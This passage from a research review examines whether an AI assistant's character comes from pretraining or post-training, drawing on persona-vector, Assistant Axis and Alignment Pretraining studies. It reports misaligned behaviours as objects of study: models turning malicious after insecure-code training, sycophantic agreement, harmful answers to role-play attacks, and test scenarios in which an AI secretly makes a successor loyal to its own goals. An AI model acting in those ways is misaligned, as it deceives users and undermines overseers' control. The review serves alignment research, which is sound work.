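where $\sigma_b$ is the typical variation between pretraining runs and $\sigma_s$ the variation between post-training seeds. With the values of 2.7 and 2.1 points estimated above, one base model with three seeds gives a standard error of 3.0 points, and three base models with one seed each give 2.0. Even unlimited seeds on a single base model could not bring it below 2.7. These values describe refusal rates, not changes at a stage, but Lu and colleagues' results suggest that those changes depend on the base model as well.

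Three base models are the minimum. If the effect varies between base models, the 95 per cent interval for its average extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way with three models, but only 1.2 with five. Detecting a modest or inconsistent effect would therefore take five. The researchers should also try each method at more than one learning rate, since Lambert and colleagues' results show how much the settings can matter.

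Supporting a claim about order would require training two more versions of each base model, one with DPO before RLVR and one with RLVR before DPO. Each method should use the same data in both versions, which would avoid the problem in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

The cost depends mostly on whether suitable base models already exist. DPO for Tülu 3 8B took 10 hours on eight H100 chips, or 80 chip-hours. Twelve such runs would cost about $2,400 at $2.50 per chip-hour, and runs on one-billion-parameter models would be far cheaper. Chang and colleagues cite a set of 7B pretraining runs that took about 15,000 chip-hours each on the older A100. At one billion parameters, researchers can avoid pretraining costs by starting from the public base models that Chang and colleagues used.

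## What stage evidence shows about model character

Even a well-designed retraining experiment explains only the behaviour it measures, such as a refusal rate. A model's character is the broader set of dispositions that stay recognisably the same across topics, wordings and settings, so no single answer can reveal it. A model that says it is unsure about a drug's side effects may have learned a stock reply to medical questions, or it may have become more likely to admit uncertainty on any topic.

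### Telling a character from a trained response

To find out which has happened, researchers have to test the model on cases unlike its training examples. Suppose two developers train the same base model to admit uncertainty, using only medical questions. The table gives invented rates at which each resulting model admits uncertainty when the evidence is thin.

| Test (per cent admitting uncertainty) | Base model | Model A | Model B |
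|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions worded as in training | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Medical questions in new wordings | 10 | 45 | 86 |
| Questions about law and plumbing | 12 | 15 | 71 |
| Medical questions without the chat template | 10 | 14 | 58 |

Model A has learned a response, while model B has learned something much closer to a character trait. The usual medical questions alone would not be enough to tell them apart.

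*More Than Just Style* (2026) uses a tougher comparison, in which both the trained model and its base model are told to go against the trained preference. If both were told to sound certain, and model B still expressed uncertainty in 40 per cent of its answers and the base model in 4 per cent, the difference between them would have shrunk from 80 points to 36. The trait would have survived at less than half its original strength.

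The open models studied so far don't look much like model B. Most of the increase in OLMo 2's first-person AI language disappeared without the chat template, and post-training gave Olmo 3 few arbitrary preferences that held across settings.

But removing the template may not be a fair test. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) treats the assistant as a character that the model plays, not as the model itself. The paper reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, given a request for a poem about cats with no chat formatting, continued the text as part of a programming notebook file. No assistant was speaking in that text, so the assistant's character had no reason to appear. A fairer test would keep the assistant as the speaker and change the format, for instance by quoting it in an email.

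Some of an assistant's preferences show up outside its own turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin flip, in which heads meant an easy probability problem and tails meant a dangerous task that the model strongly disfavours. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The preference appeared across many versions of the message, whereas the base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about one half. Anthropic probably did not train Claude to predict coin flips in users' messages, so this result is better evidence of a general disposition than refusals in ordinary chats.

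Changing the topic can weaken an assistant's character even with the template in place. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three chat models as they answered normally and as they played up to 275 other roles, from consultants to ghosts. The average difference between the two gave them a direction that measures how assistant-like a model's activity is. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end when users wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its self-awareness. Testing only coding requests would therefore make a model's character look steadier than it is for many users.

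### The case for elicitation

Researchers disagree about whether post-training creates an assistant's character or draws out one that pretraining had already formed. Marks and colleagues favour the second view. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, because predicting the next line of a novel or a forum thread requires some representation of the people in it. Post-training then selects one of these characters, the assistant, and refines it.

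Models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary coding requests may also start expressing a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues suggest that this training makes the assistant more like a character who would sabotage a user's code, and such a character probably has other bad traits. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the model learns to write the same code without becoming malicious. On their account, this is because the code is then evidence that the assistant follows instructions rather than that it is malicious.

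*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looks for more direct evidence inside Olmo 3 7B. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait. The paper studies four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 base checkpoints.

Base models don't follow instructions, so the researchers described a man called Alex in the third person, once as having the trait and once as having its opposite. The model then continued sentences about what Alex would do, for example after finding a neighbour's wallet full of cash. Each trait had five pairs of descriptions and 20 situations. GPT-4.1-mini scored the continuations from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept those that passed 50 on both. They then subtracted one average activation from the other, as in the work on refusal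 directions. To steer a model with the resulting vector $v$, they added it to the model's activation $h$ as it wrote:

$$h \leftarrow h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The average size of an activation at that layer is $\mu$, and $c$ sets the strength. For three of the traits, $c$ was 0.5, so the added vector was half as long as a typical activation.

Usable vectors appeared after about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22 per cent of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, because the method only works once a model can write coherent text. Evil was easy to steer almost from the start, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Random directions of the same size and vectors made from shuffled labels had almost no effect. The real vectors had 3 to 10 times as much effect.

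Vectors from the base checkpoints also steered the Instruct model after SFT, DPO and RLVR. SFT made the model harder to steer towards impoliteness but not towards the other traits. DPO reduced the vectors' effect on evil and sycophancy, and RLVR reduced it only slightly further. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining establishes the persona and post-training changes only how strongly it is expressed.

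Suppression here means a smaller response to the same steering. Without steering, even the final base model scored below 2 out of 100 for evil, so the result does not mean that an evil model improved. DPO seems to have made the model harder to steer towards evil, which is useful for safety but is little evidence about its ordinary behaviour.

The effects of SFT are harder to interpret. Steering towards evil worked better after SFT than before it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute this to vectors being easier to extract from instruction-tuned models, but that can't be the reason, because all the vectors in this comparison came from base checkpoints. The researchers also retuned the steering strength for the post-trained models and switched to the chat format, and either change could have contributed.

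Apertus 8B, whose earliest published checkpoint comes 1.4 per cent of the way through pretraining, showed a similar pattern except for evil. Evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion of the model's 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained model, so early vectors don't always keep working.

### The case for installation

The case for installation is based on models' default behavior. Plisiecki and colleagues call the rise in warm self-descriptions across developers "persona installation." SFT can also determine whether a model answers political questions neutrally, and it made OLMo 2 usually speak as an AI in its answers.

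The changes extend beyond models' descriptions of themselves. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-training consistently made models' behaviour less like people's, across model families, sizes and training methods. The mismatch was larger in newer models, although newer base models had become more human-like. This trend would be surprising if post-training only elicited one of the human characters in the pretraining data. It doesn't rule that out, though, because an unusually careful and polite person would also match average human behaviour poorly.

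### What "there already" means

Much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity about what it means for a model to already have a trait, which also affects the claim that refusal appears at SFT. Moskvoretskii and colleagues count a trait as already present if the model represents it and researchers can bring it out, while Plisiecki and colleagues count it only if the model shows it when answering as itself.

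Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B shows how both descriptions can fit one model. In Plisiecki and colleagues' questionnaire, the base model scored 0.47 out of 1 for distress when answering as itself, and it endorsed the distress items about equally for a typical person. After post-training, its own score was 0.08, and its score for a typical person was 0.37 higher than that. Post-training had changed the model's default answers but left it able to answer as a distressed person would.

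*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) offers a stricter test. Its clearest case of elicitation is post-training that stabilises behaviour the base model can already produce reliably. By this standard, a trait that appears only when researchers add a large vector to the model's activations is not yet present, even if the model represents it.

Some disagreement remains after the meanings are clear, because each side draws a conclusion that goes beyond its evidence. The elicitation argument runs as follows:

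1. Vectors from early in pretraining steer the finished model towards the same traits.
2. A vector that steers a model towards a trait is part of what normally produces that trait in the model.
3. A model that represents a trait early in pretraining owes its later disposition to that representation.
4. The assistant's character therefore comes from pretraining, and post-training only adjusts its strength.

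There is good evidence that steering works, except for evil in Apertus. But many different vectors can steer a model, so their success doesn't show what normally drives its behavior. The earliest vectors in Olmo 3 had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. When the researchers extracted vectors for evil from character descriptions, dialogues and stories, the similarities between them were all below 0.5, yet each one made the model's text more evil. At most one of these vectors can be the exact direction the model uses, and perhaps none is.

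A better test would be to remove a direction and check whether a trait disappears where it occurs naturally. Researchers could try this with sycophancy, which Olmo 3 shows without steering. *The Assistant Axis* reports something close to such a test in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Preventing the models' activity along the assistant direction from falling below its usual level reduced harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The direction evidently affects behaviour that users can bring about with ordinary text. However, *The Assistant Axis* extracted it from post-trained models, so the result doesn't show that they inherited it from their base models.

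The inference from representing a trait to having it as a disposition is weaker still. Olmo 3, for example, represents evil without its assistant being evil. Nearly every trait that people write about is probably available in a large base model, so its presence there can't explain why one assistant is blunt and another flatters its users. Marks and colleagues also acknowledge that post-training creates some new features, though in one study these new features made up less than 1 per cent of the total. Many of them concern refusals or questions about the model's emotions, which are central to how an assistant presents itself. Features that a model reuses from pretraining may also be easier to interpret, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

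The installation argument has its own gap:

1. A behaviour is rare in the base model and common after SFT.
2. The change comes from training, not from the change of format.
3. If a base model rarely does something by default, pretraining did not supply it.
4. Post-training therefore installed the behaviour.

Many behaviours become common after SFT, but the change of format could often be the reason, as with OLMo 2's self-descriptions. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) had to test Qwen 3 1.7B's base model in plain text, because the chat template made it produce gibberish. On introspective questions, the word "experience" appeared in 15 per cent of the base model's answers and 35 per cent of the Instruct model's. "Philosophy" rose from below the 9 per cent noise level to 34 per cent. Post-training probably contributed to both increases, but this comparison can't show how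 much.

The claim that pretraining did not supply a behaviour is the least plausible part of the argument. A few thousand example answers can train a model to say that it has no feelings, but it learned the concept of feelings from trillions of tokens of pretraining text. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the Llama 3.1 8B base model already contained the mechanism by which the Instruct version agrees with a user's stated opinion. Post-training strengthened the parts that carry the user's opinion and left the parts that retrieve the correct answer almost unchanged.

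The assistant character also seems to draw on pretraining text. *Assistant Axis* added the assistant direction to two base models and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and fewer people with a religious purpose. The paper concludes that post-training later added the association with being an AI. On this evidence, the assistant is partly a helpful human professional from the pretraining text and partly a new kind of speaker.

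### Changing how pretraining text describes AI

Asking how much pretraining still matters after identical post-training is more useful than asking whether a model's character existed before post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI.

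One version used ordinary web text, and another used web text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more used the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents, such as articles and stories, in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and behaved either well or badly. All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, based on Ai2's data for Olmo 3 Instruct.

The test described situations, such as designing a successor model, and offered two actions for each, one of them misaligned (for example, secretly making the successor loyal to the model's own goals). The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the test scenarios. Another 1,503 scenarios came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

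| Misaligned choices (per cent) | Base, covered scenarios | After SFT and DPO, covered scenarios | Base, new scenarios | After SFT and DPO, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7 | 34.9 | 39.6 | 29.2 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9 | 30.8 | 21.7 | 24.6 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9.2 | 13.2 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 50.8 | 26.9 | 40.1 | 19.0 |

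Much of the effect of training on documents about well-behaved AI remained after post-training. Before post-training, the model trained on these documents had a rate of misaligned choices 35.5 points lower than the model trained on ordinary text. Afterwards the gap was 21.7 points, about 61 per cent of the original. On the new scenarios, 58 per cent of the gap remained.

These shares may be too low. The questions for the base models began with a statement that the model was an AI, but the questions used for the post-training columns did not. With a system prompt stating that they were AI assistants, the post-trained models had rates of 41.0 and 12.4 per cent, and 81 per cent of the original difference remained.

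Removing discussion of AI had a much less durable effect, which shrank from 13.8 points to 4.1 after post-training. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so a difference that small could come from chance variation between pretraining runs.

The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI was the worst of the four before post-training, but afterwards it was better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But when they added such documents only in the last billion tokens of base training, the model was still worse than the ordinary one after post-training (45.7 per cent compared with 34.9). Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing that descriptions of malign AI lead to a more malign assistant, but this is true only of the versions trained on them late.

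Tice and colleagues provide the best causal evidence that pretraining can shape an assistant's dispositions, though the effect they found does not extend to its whole character. The effect carried over to new scenarios about AI, but the base models differed little on questionnaires about broader personality traits, such as extraversion. The post-training safety data also dealt mostly with users' harmful requests, not with AI systems seeking power or deceiving people. Post-training aimed at those risks might have removed more of the effect, and Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

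A model can also get a low score without special pretraining documents. Ai2's own Olmo 3 7B made misaligned choices 15.2 per cent of the time on the covered scenarios, close to the 13.2 per cent of the model pretrained on documents about well-behaved AI. Olmo 3 had far more pretraining and a longer post-training pipeline, so the comparison can't show which difference lowered its score.

### Character borrowed from other models

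A model trained with a fully open pipeline can still have character traits that originated in another model. Anyone can read the DeepSeek-R1 refusals that taught Olmo 3 Think to refuse, but the data doesn't show why DeepSeek-R1 phrased them as it did, or why it refused one request and answered another. The same limit applies to GPT-4.1's answers in the Instruct mixture.

Tice and colleagues' experiment has this limitation too. They controlled how much text about AI each model was trained on, but GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite helped write the synthetic documents. The documents may have conveyed those two models' general habits as well as the intended examples of good or bad behaviour.

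A model can borrow from another model without any visible sign in the text. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) reports that a student model improved at coding after learning from a teacher model's 5,664 one-word answers to unrelated prompts. The teacher had received extra coding training. The student gained 5.3 percentage points on a coding test compared with a matched control.

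That student shared a base model with its teacher, and the skill was coding rather than a character trait. Olmo 3 doesn't share a base model with DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4.1, so this particular effect may not apply to it. But political preferences have passed from Llama to OLMo 2 through answers to ordinary questions, so traits can also pass between models with different base models.

Researchers can measure borrowing without access to the original model's training. They could keep Olmo 3's SFT prompts, have several different models write the answers, and train a copy of the base model on each set. Traits that varied with the writer would be at least partly borrowed. If a trait stayed the same, it would more likely come from the prompts, the base model, or habits that all the writers share. Having people write some of the answers would help identify those shared habits.

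### Transfer to leading commercial models

The leading commercial models are probably much larger than Olmo 3, and their developers don't publish the data or the checkpoints. There are still reasons to expect some findings to carry over. *Assistant Axis* found that the main difference between assistant-like and other roles was very similar in the three chat models it studied, although Google, Alibaba and Meta had developed them separately. Plisiecki and colleagues also found the rise in warm self-descriptions in models from every developer they surveyed. Commercial developers also start by pretraining on human text, which is the basis of the elicitation account.

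Anthropic's researchers can compare Claude with its base model, and their findings fit the open evidence fairly well. Marks and colleagues find that Claude reuses many internal features from pretraining, but the coin-flip experiment, which an outside researcher could not have done, shows that post-training also created preferences the base model lacked.

The first reason to doubt transfer to other models is the amount of post-training. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning could teach a model behaviour that does not come from any character in the pretraining text. They did not notice their account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it plausible that this will happen. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used between about 100,000 and 170,000 prompts, so it may be weak evidence about models trained with far more.

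Commercial developers may also train on a written description of the character they want. According to the RLHF Book lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022. The model used a list of principles, called a constitution, to criticise and revise its own answers and to produce preference data. The version Anthropic published in 2023 drew on sources including the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. By 2024, character training was an explicit part of Claude's post-training.

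Marks and colleagues describe the current constitution as partly an attempt to create a new model of what an AI assistant can be, with traits that are rare in fiction, such as comfort with having no lasting memory. They also recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to pretraining, and say that Anthropic has trained on such material in a separate mid-training phase. A character described in this way could enter through mid-training text, example answers and preference data at once. Knowing which stage it came from would then be less informative than knowing what the description contained and how closely the model follows it.

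Olmo 3 has nothing comparable to Claude's constitution. Its 290 identity prompts are mostly too few and too narrow to define a personality, and much of its manner comes from the text its teacher models generated. If Claude is unusually calm about being switched off, results from Olmo 3 can't show whether the constitution is responsible.

Open models are better evidence of what training can do than of what it did to a particular commercial model. The OLMo 2 experiments show that preference pairs can weaken refusals without anyone intending it, so commercial developers have good reason to check their own pairs. They don't measure how often this happens at OpenAI or Google. Claims that a trait appears at a particular stage are even less likely to apply to commercial models, because DPO affects sycophancy differently in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, even though both come from the same institute.

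An open pipeline could narrow the gap by adding a written constitution. Researchers would train several base models with the constitution and several without it, keeping the prompts and the amount of training the same. They would then test the intended traits on new topics and in new formats. They would also need a version with a different constitution, since a long, consistent description might make a model's behaviour steadier whatever traits it described.
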